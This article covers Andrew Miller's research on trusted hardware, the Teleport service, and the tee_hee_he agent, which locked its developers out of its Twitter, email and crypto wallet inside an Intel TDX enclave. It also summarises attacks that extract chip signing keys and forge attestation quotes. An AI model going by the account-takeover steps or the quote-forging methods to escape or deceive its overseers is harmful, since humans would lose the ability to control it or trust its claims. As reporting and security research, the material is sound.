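# Andrew Miller on Verifiably Autonomous AI Agents Secured by Trusted Hardware

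## Miller's path to trusted hardware and the Teleport service, to summer 2024

Andrew Miller, who posts online as @socrates1024, is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) working on cryptocurrencies, cryptography and computer security. In October 2024 he and five others released tee_hee_he, an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out). They had sealed the agent's passwords and keys inside a secure processor so outsiders could check that no human held them.

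Anyone can open a social media account and announce that an AI runs it, but followers can't tell whether the person who holds the password is writing the posts by hand or stepping in when the program does something awkward. The experiment addressed this problem through verifiable autonomy, which is autonomy that outsiders can check by evidence, without relying on the developer's word. Miller arrived at it through trusted hardware, a technology he had disliked for years.

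### From computer graphics to cryptocurrency

Miller started in graphics. For his master's project at the University of Central Florida, he used a Microsoft Kinect, a 3D camera, to scan toy building blocks as someone assembled them, while a projector elsewhere showed instructions for following along. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Zero Knowledge, he described the project and called himself a terrible graduate student the first time around. He found Bitcoin through its developers' chat room and moved to the University of Maryland in 2013, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's *MC2 Doctoral Student Spreads His Wealth of Bitcoin Knowledge* (2015).

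At Maryland, Miller volunteered for a survey of Bitcoin research that Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was organizing. He says the job was partly diplomatic because academics kept publishing ideas that Bitcoin developers had already argued over in their forums, and the developers were furious that nobody cited them.

Two 2016 papers set Miller's direction. Hawk combined smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In an auction, for example, a programmer wrote the public part as an ordinary contract and the private part as a separate program, which a compiler turned into something a participant could prove. HoneyBadgerBFT addressed consensus, the problem of getting many computers to agree when some may send false information. Its protocol worked even when messages could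 take arbitrarily long to arrive. Miller defended his thesis in July 2016, according to his university page, and joined UIUC that fall, according to Illinois ECE's *Miller discusses cryptocurrency on new Engineering at Illinois podcast*.

He also took part in launching Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Its proofs needed a one-off ceremony in which six people each generated a piece of a secret and then destroyed it. The scheme was safe if at least one of the six destroyed their piece. Miller remembers sleeping on a mattress beside his computer during the 24 hours it took, and hitting the machine with a sledgehammer afterwards. He became chair and president of the Zcash Foundation when it started in 2017 with an endowment then worth almost $13 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Announcing the Zcash Foundation and its board of directors*. Van Valkenburgh (2025), leaving the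 board, still called Miller its chairman in *My Resignation and Thanks*. The community wiki ZecHub still does too, in an entry about a change of executive director that runs to January 2027.

Illinois ECE's faculty page, *Andrew Miller*, still listed him in June 2026. His own page lists him as an associate professor, an associate director of the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts (IC3), and a visiting researcher at Flashbots, which tries to stop traders from profiting by jumping ahead of other people's blockchain transactions. The newest papers on that page date from 2023 and 2024, so some of these titles may have lapsed. Miller had recently joined Flashbots, on sabbatical, when he gave a talk there in June 2023.

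### What a TEE does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program so that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter it. On an ordinary server, the administrator can read anything in memory, including passwords, but a TEE keeps even the operating system out of the program's memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Miller likes that these features are already in ordinary server chips and that anyone can program them. Using the TEE in a phone often requires some help from Apple's or Google's app store.

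A distant user cannot see what program the machine is running, so secrecy alone would not help them. Remote attestation lets a TEE prove to that user which program it is running. When the program starts, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single byte. The program generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key secret. The processor then signs a certificate, called a quote, that contains the fingerprint and the public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

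The user checks the signature, builds the program from its published source code, and sees whether the two fingerprints match. If they do, and the chip works as advertised, any message signed with the private key came from that program. The user still has to read the source code, or trust somebody who has, because a quote identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. Connecting to the right machine is a separate problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying a quote to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

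Encumbrance means placing an account's password or key inside a TEE, so that it can be used only under the TEE program's rules. In the version Miller described on Zero Knowledge, the account's owner goes through the website's usual "forgot password" procedure, but the new password ends up inside the TEE and the owner no longer has it. The program might post only on Tuesdays, or only when a smart contract triggers it, and the website has no way to detect this. The abstract for a lecture by Miller (2025), *Account Encumbrance, bringing the magic of TEEs to Web2 and Web3*, describes the aim as "permissionless interoperability", meaning that outside software can work with a web service whether or not the service has agreed to it.

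Miller acknowledges that this also makes encumbrance contentious. It lets people change who may use an account without asking the company that issued it. A voter whose voting key is held in a TEE can sell the vote, and the buyer can be sure of getting it. People can split up or auction a token that its issuer meant for one person to hold. Miller credits the idea to Ari Juels, Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues, whose paper *Complete Knowledge* is subtitled "Preventing Encumbrance of Cryptographic Secrets".

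### Why he changed his mind

For years Miller ignored trusted hardware because, he told Zero Knowledge, he thought the whole concept was "bad for users and bad for freedom". He had come to Bitcoin with free-software and libertarian sympathies, and had once wanted to be a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. People with that outlook saw a chip that keeps secrets from its owner mainly as a way for media companies to enforce copying restrictions.

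Even so, he co-authored two papers from this period that used TEEs, and both anticipate his later work. DelegaTEE (2018) put a logged-in website session into a TEE so that the account's owner could lend or sell limited access to it. Ekiden (2019) ran smart contracts on private data inside TEEs, and Dawn Song and others turned it into a blockchain called Oasis. Miller describes his later tutorial project at Flashbots as a way of "speed-running" Ekiden. In that project, the program in the TEE keeps track of a blockchain and does only what the blockchain authorizes, a pattern he considers one of the most important in the field.

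Miller himself chose to work on multiparty computation (MPC), cryptography that lets several computers calculate on data split among them without any of them seeing all of it. Zero-knowledge proofs were not enough for his purposes because whoever makes the proof has to know the secret. They work for proving facts about your own money, but not for running an auction in which nobody should see all the bids. His group, the Decentralized Systems Lab, won a National Science Foundation career award to continue its MPC work. One MPC project, Ratel, took nearly three years. The tools were so slow and awkward that the group stuck to simplified applications, such as an automated exchange that hid how much money it held.

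Meanwhile the developers of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs on TEEs, got similar results with far less effort. They ran the code of existing public exchanges and lending services, nearly unchanged, with private data. Miller found this inspiring, though he had complaints about their privacy claims.

Speed was not what decided it. He says that he would have kept grinding away at performance if that had been the only trouble. What stopped him was collusion, and a toy example shows why. Suppose the secret is 7. Somebody picks a line that starts at 7, say f(x) = 7 + 3x, and gives three computers one point each: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. The first computer, with only its 10, knows nothing, since a line through one point can start anywhere. But the first two together can work out 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. (Real systems do this with a different kind of arithmetic, and usually with curves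 that take more points to pin down.)

The two operators can do this sum on a laptop while the official protocol runs as normal. They learn the inputs and every intermediate value as well as the final answer. Nobody else can detect this, and honest operators cannot prove that they haven't done it. Miller called this "the biggest brick wall", and it led him to conclude that TEEs were necessary even if MPC worked perfectly.

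The argument is correct about MPC, but it favors TEEs less than it first appears to, because a TEE can also fail without the user noticing. Miller grants that Intel could sign a false quote for a program that protects nothing, and that someone with the chip in a laboratory might extract data from it. MPC protects a key as long as the number of dishonest operators stays below the threshold, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The user therefore has to choose between trusting that the operators will not collude and trusting that the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the hardware.

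There are reasons to find it easier to trust a chip than to trust operators not to collude. Operators can collude without special skill or equipment, while extracting a key from a chip takes both. Miller also argues that in the cloud, Intel makes the chip but Microsoft holds it, and neither would want to embarrass itself in front of its corporate customers for a small gain. His example is Flashbots, which mostly needs to keep a trade hidden for about 20 seconds. His argument seems right for a trade but is less reassuring for a password, which has to stay secret for as long as the account matters.

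In *SUAVE smart contract programming model*, a talk on how to deploy TEEs, Miller (2023) ranked the options from loosest to most secure. At the loose end, anybody with a suitable chip may join. In the middle, only approved cloud companies may. At the secure end, the system falls back on MPC or a related kind of encryption, so breaking one machine gains the attacker nothing. A year later, on the podcast, he described his long-term ideal as running the MPC computers inside TEEs, preferably from more than one or two manufacturers, so that an attacker would also have to break the hardware on several machines. This argument supports combining MPC with TEEs more strongly than it supports using a TEE alone.

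Miller also argues that however good cryptography gets, some systems need an irreversible write, which no cryptographic protocol can supply because software can be copied. For example, the owner of a perfectly scrambled program that signs one message and then stops could save a copy before running it, let it sign, then restore the copy and let it sign again. Scrambling hides what is inside the program but doesn't prevent it from being copied. Something outside the program has to record that its one use is gone. Miller said trusted hardware was the only thing he could think of that could do this, though he allowed that there might be others.

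The first half of this is convincing. The second half conflicts with his own practice, because a TEE is also poor at keeping track of past state. A program in SGX saves its data in encrypted files on the host's disk, and a dishonest host can replace a file with last week's version. Miller lists such replay attacks among the pitfalls of TEEs and says that the remedy generally involves a blockchain. But users of a blockchain have to trust a large group of computers not to rewrite its history together. The computers in an MPC system can also count requests and refuse a second one, if enough of them are honest. So the irreversible step also depends on an assumption about who will behave honestly. The TEE keeps the secret and follows a record that others maintain.

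### Teleport

Teleport, a small service built on that division of labor, went online in 2024. On the Zero Knowledge podcast, Miller said "we" when discussing the work but credited it especially to Xinyuan (Xyn) Sun of Flashbots and Ryan MacArthur, who had a grant from the Ethereum Foundation. The notes for an episode of another podcast, Into the Bytecode's *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research, and the early days*, describe Miller as "working on product at Teleport".

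The service dealt with a gap in how Twitter (now X) shares access. An outside app can ask a user for permission through OAuth, a standard that gives the app a token in place of the user's password. Twitter offered two useful levels of permission, read access and read-write access. An app that wants to post once has to ask for the second, which also lets it delete posts, unfollow people and change the profile photo, for as long as the token lasts. Teleport takes the broad permission and narrows it:

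1. The user writes a policy for a new link, and an approval window describes that policy. The TEE requires this step, and the rest of the website cannot skip it.
2. Twitter issues a read-write token, which goes to the program in the TEE and stays there. As far as Twitter is concerned, the user has handed over the whole account.
3. The program creates a link that is good for one post. It records the link as an NFT, a unique token that people can trade, on a blockchain called Base.
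4. The user sends the link to a friend, sells it, auctions it or pledges it as collateral.
5. Whoever ends up with the link writes a post. The program has GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compare the post with the user's policy.
6. The program publishes the post only after the holder has redeemed the NFT on the blockchain. A used link is dead, since the blockchain shows that it is spent.

The sample policies in Teleport's description are playful. One allows only posts about cute cats with "good positive pro-social vibes". Another, which includes a web address where the model can look up the result, allows a post only if Germany beats Spain at Euro 2024. The suggested uses include letting friends mock you from your own account after you lose a bet. The builders also called Teleport a first step towards AI systems that deal with one another, with existing web accounts as "the substrate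 for autonomous agents to run on".

The language model is a weak point in the design. It runs on OpenAI's computers, not in the TEE. The TEE can guarantee that the program queried the model and followed its answer, but not that the answer was sensible.

Teleport's auditing guide, *Threat Model and Security Goals*, states the goal informally: if a user clicks "Approve" five times, at most five posts should be possible. An outside auditor can read the source code, build it, and compare the build's fingerprint with the one in the quote. The program in the TEE generates the private key for the web address tee.teleport.best, and a certificate authority certifies the matching public key. Certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs, so the auditor can look for impostors by listing every certificate for that address and looking for a quote to match each one.

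If the operators secretly ran a second copy of the site outside the TEE to collect tokens, they would need a certificate for it. That certificate would appear in the logs without a matching attestation quote, but by then the operators might already have posted whatever they liked with the tokens. The guide describes this protection as "auditability, rather than prevention". It deters operators who have a reputation to lose, provided that somebody does the audit.

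The guide also lists what the auditor must assume: users check the web address before they approve, the logs are complete, Base does not reverse its records, and Alchemy, the company whose service Teleport uses to read Base, reports those records truthfully. The guide does not cover what happens to a link after its creation, when it passes through a part of the website that runs outside the TEE. The fingerprint check is also unreliable, because the build pulls in system libraries that change over time, so an auditor who rebuilds the program later may get a different fingerprint. The team kept a copy of the original build image as a workaround. The description and the guide list different fingerprints, presumably for different releases, and an auditor would have to resolve that discrepancy first. No professional had audited Teleport, and its builders called it "a provocative stunt".

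### The Bobu magic show

Teleport's live trial was a magic show on YouTube. Azuki, an NFT brand, has a character named Bobu, and people who own Bobu tokens vote on what to do with him. For the trick, members of the audience lent their Twitter accounts, and the accounts all posted together in a sort of digital flash mob. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, in *TEE-enabled Social Games*, describe how it worked. (The other two authors are Roshan Palakkal and Miller.)

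The show needed only one post from each volunteer, but each had to click through Twitter's standard request for full read-write access. The worry was that the organizers might later be tempted to make "just one more post", or might lose the tokens to malware that used the accounts to advertise fraudulent coins. The team ran a separate copy of Teleport for the show and kept the tokens inside its TEE. A contract on another blockchain, Arbitrum, served as a counter that only goes up, so that nobody could use a token twice. An event log on Arbitrum recorded the volunteers' Twitter IDs and the post. The volunteers also saw a notice with the narrower terms and a reminder that they could withdraw consent in their Twitter settings.

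The paper explains why the trick used a TEE instead of other tools. With zero-knowledge proofs alone, the prover would hold the credentials and could steal them. With MPC, the audience would have to trust the operators not to collude. zkTLS lets people prove what a website has shown them, but each volunteer would have had to post by hand, prove it, and put down a deposit that they would lose if they backed out. A volunteer willing to lose the deposit could still have spoiled the trick. With the TEE, each volunteer clicked once and the program did the rest.

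The show is modest evidence for the design. It demonstrates that the design could run in public with real accounts, but the stakes were low and there was no known attempt to break it. The write-up doesn't give the number of volunteers and leaves the examination of the audit log to a later post. The team kept changing the code until shortly before the performance. Bad data from QuickNode, the company that relayed Arbitrum's records, could have disrupted the one-post rule. A human could also still have stopped the show, since whoever owned the app's developer account at Twitter could have revoked its keys.

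Only the TEE held the OAuth token, but each volunteer still owned their account and could cancel the token at any time. Sun and colleagues call this partial encumbrance. It suited a magic trick, but for uses with higher stakes they suggested full encumbrance, in which the TEE takes over the account itself.

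## tee_hee_he, an AI agent with sole control of its accounts, autumn 2024

In October 2024, tee_hee_he put full encumbrance into practice, with an AI agent as the account's user. Its creators were responding to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had just made AI agents famous among cryptocurrency traders, although a human still held the chatbot's accounts.

### Truth Terminal and the agent boom

The researcher Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal by fine-tuning an open Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, according to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He gave it limited freedom to post on Twitter. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Traders created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in response to Truth Terminal's posts, and its share of the tokens made it a millionaire on October 20, as Lazar recounted in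 *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (2024).

Outsiders could not tell how much of this was the model's doing. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal wrote all of its own tweets but that he controlled its wallet, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. He told Agnew that he chose among the model's possible continuations and steered towards novel ones. Both statements can be true, since a person can select every post without writing any of them. Ayrey also credited the bot with creating a website it had not created, according to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*.

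GOAT fell by nearly 60% after a humanlike typo in one of the posts, presumably because some traders concluded that a person was typing. Ayrey said the typo occurred because the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter. Even specialists have misdescribed the arrangement. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) write in *Trustless Autonomy* that Truth Terminal managed its Twitter account and wallet independently, which contradicts what Ayrey said about the wallet.

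Imitators followed quickly. ElizaOS, an open-source kit for building such agents, helped put thousands of them online. The market value of AI agent tokens (price times number of tokens) rose from $4.8 billion in October 2024 to $15.5 billion in December, according to Cointelegraph's *AI agents market cap surges 222% in Q4 2024 driven by Solana*. Hu and colleagues give $10 billion for December, probably because trackers differ on which tokens to count. Market value measures what traders would pay for the tokens, so it is poor evidence that the agents did anything useful. The sector later lost almost half its value and most of the tokens fell to zero, according to DL News' *AI agent tokens drop 50% in weeks*. CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap* has since put the total at about $2.8 billion.

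The six creators of tee_hee_he came from Teleport and Nous Research, an AI company. Besides Miller, they included Sun and Palakkal, who had worked on the Bobu magic show. The other three, ropirito, karan4d and dillonrolnick, signed with their handles. All six published their reasoning jointly, so it should be attributed to the group rather than to Miller alone.

In the launch post on the Nous Research website, the creators call the difficulty the "mechanical turk problem", after an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. A developer who has seen a password can promise to forget it, but people can't forget things on purpose, and nobody could check if they did. They therefore wanted a password that no developer had ever seen.

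### The handover

They started with accounts that humans had opened and had to end with accounts that only the program could use. The program ran in a TDX virtual machine and operated a web browser with no screen attached. Nous Research gives the steps:

1. The developers give the program the address and password of an account at Cock.li, an email provider. The program checks that the account has no recovery options, makes up a new password inside the TEE and switches the account to it.
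2. The program logs in to Twitter and replaces that password in the same way.
3. It makes the Cock.li address the contact address for the Twitter account. It then deletes any phone number, disconnects any outside apps and logs out every open session.
4. It requests an OAuth token with permission to read, post and send direct messages, and approves the request itself by logging in through the browser.

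The email account has to come first because Twitter sends password resets there. A developer who could still open the mailbox could reset the new Twitter password within minutes. Each deletion in the third step removes another way back in. A phone number might allow a reset by text message, an old app might still hold a token, and an office laptop might still be logged in.

The program could have kept controlling the browser after that, but the creators preferred the token because it was simpler to use and less likely to trigger Twitter's checks for unusual activity. They had the agent post every 30 minutes.

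The Ethereum wallet was much easier. Whoever has the private key controls the money, and no company can reset the key. The program generated a key inside the TEE and never passed it to an outside service.

Email is a weak point in this design. The creators considered running a mail server inside the TEE, but chose Cock.li because it allowed accounts without a recovery address and its password page was easy to automate. This kept the developers out of the mailbox, but the people who run Cock.li could presumably still read a password reset message and take over the Twitter account. The creators do not mention Cock.li among the parties they had to trust.

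### Checking the claim from outside

Right after changing the password, the program requested a quote from the processor. A quote has a field that the program can fill in, and tee_hee_he's code put the name of the Twitter account there. The code does this only after taking over the account, so a valid quote containing the name is evidence that the takeover happened.

In principle, a skeptical follower only had to run the usual attestation checks, on the code's hash and Intel's signature, and then look for the account name. Phala did most of this with the real quote, though it had an interest in a good result because it develops dstack, the software that ran the agent's virtual machine.

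Comparing the hash takes some arithmetic because the quote does not contain the program's hash directly. It contains the final value of a register called RTMR3, which summarizes a log of what the machine loaded. The register starts at zero, and every log entry changes it by the same rule:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the entry)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The log for tee_hee_he had three entries, which were hashes of the machine's file system (beginning 5ec11fc7), the application's configuration file (70ec07c3) and a certificate (ca0d145f). Anybody can start from zero, apply the rule three times and compare the result with the quote. Phala did so and got the same value, which begins 547fcba4. Changing any entry, or the order of the entries, would have produced a different value.

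One line of the configuration file identifies the packaged application by its hash (50c3f8a0), and anyone could download that package from Docker Hub, a public software library. The evidence therefore links Intel's signature to the register, the register to the configuration file, and the file to a particular package.

However, the follower could not check the configuration file by hashing it, because it also contained the API keys the program needed to use outside services. Phala's solution was a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the right hash contains the right package line. The proof covers only that line, but the same file also sets the program's startup arguments and environment variables, so a skeptic had to trust that nothing in the hidden part changed how the program behaved.

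Rebuilding the code was also harder than the launch post implied. Phala acknowledged that the virtual machine's base image was "not fully reproducible" yet, a problem Teleport's auditors also faced. A skeptic could download the finished image and inspect it, but that is much more work than reading source code. Three registers in the attestation quote are supposed to describe the Linux kernel and the first files it loads, but two of them contain only zeros. Phala doesn't explain why, and an auditor would want to know, though the reason may be innocent.

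Some of the problems came from haste. The launch post had the word "TODO" where the links to the quote and the software images should have been, and the team released the code about three hours after announcing the agent. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the README (introductory file) that accompanies the code, contains the missing links to the quote and the package. It also points to a code base called nousflash and does not mention Eliza, so Hu and colleagues are probably wrong to call the experiment the first complete use of Eliza inside a TEE.

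If every step succeeds anyway, and nobody had broken the hardware, the follower knows that a particular program ran on Intel hardware and took over the account. If they have also read the code and found no way for the password to leak, they can conclude that no developer was posting by hand.

But the language model ran somewhere else. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to language models, and the creators acknowledge that they trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could have typed the replies, and the quote would still have been valid. The risk was small here because OpenRouter had little reason to interfere with a joke account, but it would be larger for an agent that managed other people's savings. Whoever supplied the API keys could presumably also cancel them and leave the agent with nothing to post.

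X had more power still, since it could suspend the account or give it to somebody else without the password that the TEE protected from the developers. The creators describe true property as "what one can independently defend", and by that definition the Twitter account was never fully the agent's. The Ethereum wallet comes much closer to meeting the definition.

### The puppet argument

The creators concluded from their design that an AI unable to prove exclusive ownership of its accounts is "just a sophisticated puppet" rather than an agent.

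They describe an agent as a model, a memory, a program that connects them, and a set of accounts. On an ordinary server, the developer can change any of these without followers noticing, so followers cannot attribute a post to the AI when the developer could have written it. To prevent this, the model, memory and program must be tamper-proof but can be public, while the account credentials must be both tamper-proof and secret. Remote attestation lets followers check that these conditions hold, at least for the parts inside the TEE.

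This shows that, without evidence, followers can't tell whether an agent is independent or controlled by a person. An agent may still be independent without that evidence. If Ayrey had left Truth Terminal alone for a week, that week's posts would have been the model's own, even though he could not have proved it.

Exclusive control of an account is also not enough to make a program autonomous. A program could take over a Twitter account by the same procedure and then post the next line of a telephone directory every 30 minutes. It would pass every test that tee_hee_he passed, but nobody would call it autonomous. Exclusive control means that nobody else can use the account. Whether the program makes real decisions depends on the model and on how much the program lets the model decide.

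Hu and colleagues distinguish autonomy from sovereignty. They define autonomy as the capacity to perceive, decide and act towards goals without continuous human oversight, though somebody may still be able to step in. They define sovereignty as control over one's own resources that no higher power can override. Exclusive control is mostly a matter of sovereignty. An agent can have a lot of autonomy without exclusive control, like an employee who works unsupervised but can be fired.

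Another objection is that the creators wrote the program and set its posting schedule, so the agent was carrying out their design even when they could not intervene. They anticipated this, and claimed only that nobody was controlling it after the setup. The claim is modest but useful, since followers of tee_hee_he had reason to believe that no developer had rewritten a post, deleted an embarrassing one or added an advertisement.

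A simpler method could have provided some of this benefit. As the creators point out, an agent could sign each message with a private key that only its program holds, and followers could ignore unsigned messages. The developers could then keep the Twitter password without being able to pass off their own posts as the agent's. But they could still delete its posts, and most people would never check a signature. Giving the agent sole control of the account solves both problems.

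### Exclusive control for seven days

In the README, Nous Research lists three requirements for true AI autonomy: exclusive control, verifiable independence and irrevocable delegation. Irrevocable delegation means that the transfer of control to the AI "must be technically irreversible". But the same file lists a seven-day recovery period for administrators among the security features.

According to the launch post, the program would print the account credentials to a debug log seven days after the launch. A human administrator could then recover the account or move it to a new AI owner. The experiment therefore failed the README's third requirement by design. Printing the credentials also conflicts with the post's statement that the passwords never leave the TEE. The creators do not say whether the program would release the Ethereum key too.

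The agent also depended on a single machine. The README lists this as a limitation, and in the launch post the creators note that they could "simply pull the power plug". During the first week they could silence the agent this way, but they could not post in its name. Because the experiment was about who was speaking, preventing them from posting mattered more than preventing a shutdown, and it was sensible for them to keep a way to turn the agent off.

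The quote records that the program took over the account, and it is still valid on the eighth day, after the timer has run out. A newcomer who checked only the signature and the hashes would conclude that no human had the password. To learn that the guarantee had expired, they would have to find the timer in the code and know the launch date.

### The $TEE token, the end of the timer and TEE.CEO

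tee_hee_he made its first post at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, 2024, according to Phala's timeline. The creators announced it at 4:11, and at 4:45 somebody launched a token called $TEE. Its market value approached $50 million within six hours and then fell back to $20 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024). The agent's profile disclaimed any connection with tokens, as did the launch post.

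Some traders were suspicious because the first address to send the agent money had also bought $TEE very early and kept most of its holding, ChainCatcher reported. This is weak evidence of an inside job, since the agent had given its wallet address in its first post, and anybody who saw the post could have sent money and bought the token.

Phala overstated the case when it argued that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent and the token had no link. A reader of the code could confirm that the program did not create the token, but attestation does not show what the creators or their friends did with their own wallets.

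The seven days ended on November 5. There appears to be no public record of whether the program then printed the credentials, whether anybody used them, or whether the creators handed the account to another program. The team was still updating the code on November 7.

*TEE.CEO*, a later write-up, describes a project that a group including Sun built in 48 hours at the ETHGlobal hackathon in Bangkok, with guidance from Miller. One half of the project ran in Intel TDX "alongside tee_hee_he", which suggests that the older agent was still running. The write-up doesn't identify who had the password by then.

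The project was an AI "catgirl CEO" named Sxysama with two personalities. The public one promoted other hackathon projects, gave test tokens to those that scored above 30 points, and tried to collect 100 single-use tweet permissions for flash mobs like the one in the magic show. The private one offered candid advice and was supposed to delete every conversation in a way that users could verify. Its builders wanted to run its language model inside a TEE on an Nvidia H200 graphics chip, which would have addressed tee_hee_he's weakness with OpenRouter. However, they also described the model as a combination that included Gemini and OpenAI, whose commercial models normally run on Google's and OpenAI's own servers, so it is unclear how much of the computation the TEE covered. Sxysama also got an unofficial token, this time on Solana.

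## How far the hardware can be trusted, 2022 to 2026

tee_hee_he's proof of autonomy depended on an Intel chip keeping its secrets. Some of those secrets belonged to the agent: its passwords, its Twitter token and its wallet key. Anyone who extracted them could post or spend money as the agent, and followers would have no way to notice.

The chip also has its own signing key, which it uses to certify quotes. Someone who extracts that key can forge a quote for any program, including one running on an ordinary laptop. The key can come from any chip that followers accept, so the forger doesn't need access to the agent's machine. A developer with such a key could type an agent's posts by hand and still show a quote with the right program hash and account name. A leaked signing key therefore undermines the evidence for all agents, unlike a leaked password, which compromises only one.

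### SGX.Fail

Miller knew about both dangers before tee_hee_he, having written the study *SGX.Fail* with van Schaik, Seto and seven others. *SGX.Fail* sorts the attacks then known on SGX partly by who can stop them. Programmers can defend against some of them. For example, an attacker who watches which parts of memory a program uses learns little if the program is written so that the pattern doesn't depend on secret data. But when an attack reads protected memory directly or tampers with the chip's voltage, programmers generally have to wait for Intel to update the chip's internal code.

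These updates arrive slowly. SGX assumes that the operating system may be hostile, so the motherboard's manufacturer has to release each fix as an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. The team collected about 173,000 such updates from six manufacturers and timed the fixes for six flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days to cover half of its products, while HP took 25 and Lenovo took 125. These figures leave out products that never got a fix. Once an update is released, the owner has to install it by hand. Until then, a service can either reject unpatched machines and lose users or accept them and risk exposing its secrets.

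Secret Network, the TEE blockchain whose progress had impressed Miller, was one of the study's two test cases. Every machine on the network held the same 32-byte seed, from which it derived the keys to everyone's data. The seed had not changed since the network began. In August 2022, researchers published a flaw in recent Intel chips, but for months Intel's attestation service still rated some vulnerable machines as trusted. The SGX.Fail team bought one, joined the network with it and extracted the seed.

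They could have used the seed to read every balance and transfer in the network's history, but for ethical reasons they decrypted only their own. They could not have stolen funds, because Secret's ledger did not rely on the TEEs to prevent theft. Secret moved to a new seed, which protected later transactions. Earlier transactions remain on the blockchain, and anyone who extracted the old seed can still read them.

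The other test case, PowerDVD, was a movie player that used SGX to enforce copying restrictions, the use of trusted hardware that people with Miller's outlook had most disliked. PowerDVD accepted unpatched machines. The team extracted a signing key from an old Intel chip, ran part of the player outside SGX and gave it a forged quote. The vendor's server could not distinguish the forged quote from a genuine one, and it sent the player the secret keys for playing discs. A follower who checks a forged quote from an AI agent cannot distinguish it from a genuine one either.

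In slides about the study, van Schaik and colleagues told developers to "assume SGX is going to break" and plan for it. In their paper, they recommend using several separate keys instead of one master key, so that a single leak exposes less.

### The attacks on server memory

On personal computers, SGX protected memory with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes in which each one summarizes those below it, up to a single value inside the processor. If anyone altered the memory or restored an old copy, the hashes no longer matched. The tree took up space and time, and it limited protected memory to 128 megabytes, according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025). Intel wanted to reduce this overhead for servers, as *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021) explains. The server version had no tree and could protect 512 gigabytes.

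Miller raised the change at a TEE salon in San Francisco in June 2025, under the heading "Intel got rid of the merkle tree securing memory. Wat do?" His slot followed a talk by Daniel Genkin, who co-wrote SGX.Fail with Miller. Within five months, Genkin's group published two attacks on server memory, and a European group published a third.

All three attacks exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. An observer can't read this text directly but can recognize repeats and gradually work out what they stand for. The attacker needs physical access to the server to fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the memory and its slot. The two attacks from Genkin's group only observe the memory traffic, while the European one also redirects it.

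The figures below come from the researchers, from Intel and from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

| Attack | Published | Equipment cost | Affected technology | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | September 30, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A signing key in under 45 minutes |
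| Battering RAM | September 30, 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 28, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | An Intel signing key in about 15 minutes |

(SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. DDR5 is the newer generation of memory.)

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who created TEE.fail, write in *Poster* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used secondhand parts. Their Intel machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust rating, so the attack did not depend on the slow updates that SGX.Fail had documented. They forged a TDX quote with nonsense in place of program hashes, and it passed verification.

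TEE.fail appeared one day short of a year after tee_hee_he's first post, and it broke TDX, the technology the agent had used. Chuang and colleagues report that they could defeat TDX's protection for every application that relies on dstack, the software that ran tee_hee_he's virtual machine. There is no sign that anybody forged tee_hee_he's quote, but nobody can now rule out forgery from the quote alone. The researchers also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. Moving an agent's language model into a graphics chip's TEE, as the builders of Sxysama wanted, would therefore not have solved the problem.

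Several services were vulnerable to these attacks. The WireTap team joined Secret's test network with a forged quote and received the network's seed. TEE.fail worked against a test copy of BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks, and against a test version of Automata's service for checking quotes on a blockchain. Projects that relied on Automata included ElizaOS, the kit used to build many of the 2024 agents.

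Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel restates its position that these physical attacks are outside the scope of what its products protect against. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and, for the kind of technique used in Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how existing chips encrypt memory.

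This position is consistent with the companies' earlier documents, which left physical security to the data center. But many blockchain projects had chosen TEEs to avoid having to trust whoever ran the machine. Miller co-wrote a 2025 paper about this mismatch, *Narrowing the gap between TEEs threat model and deployment strategies*, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites.

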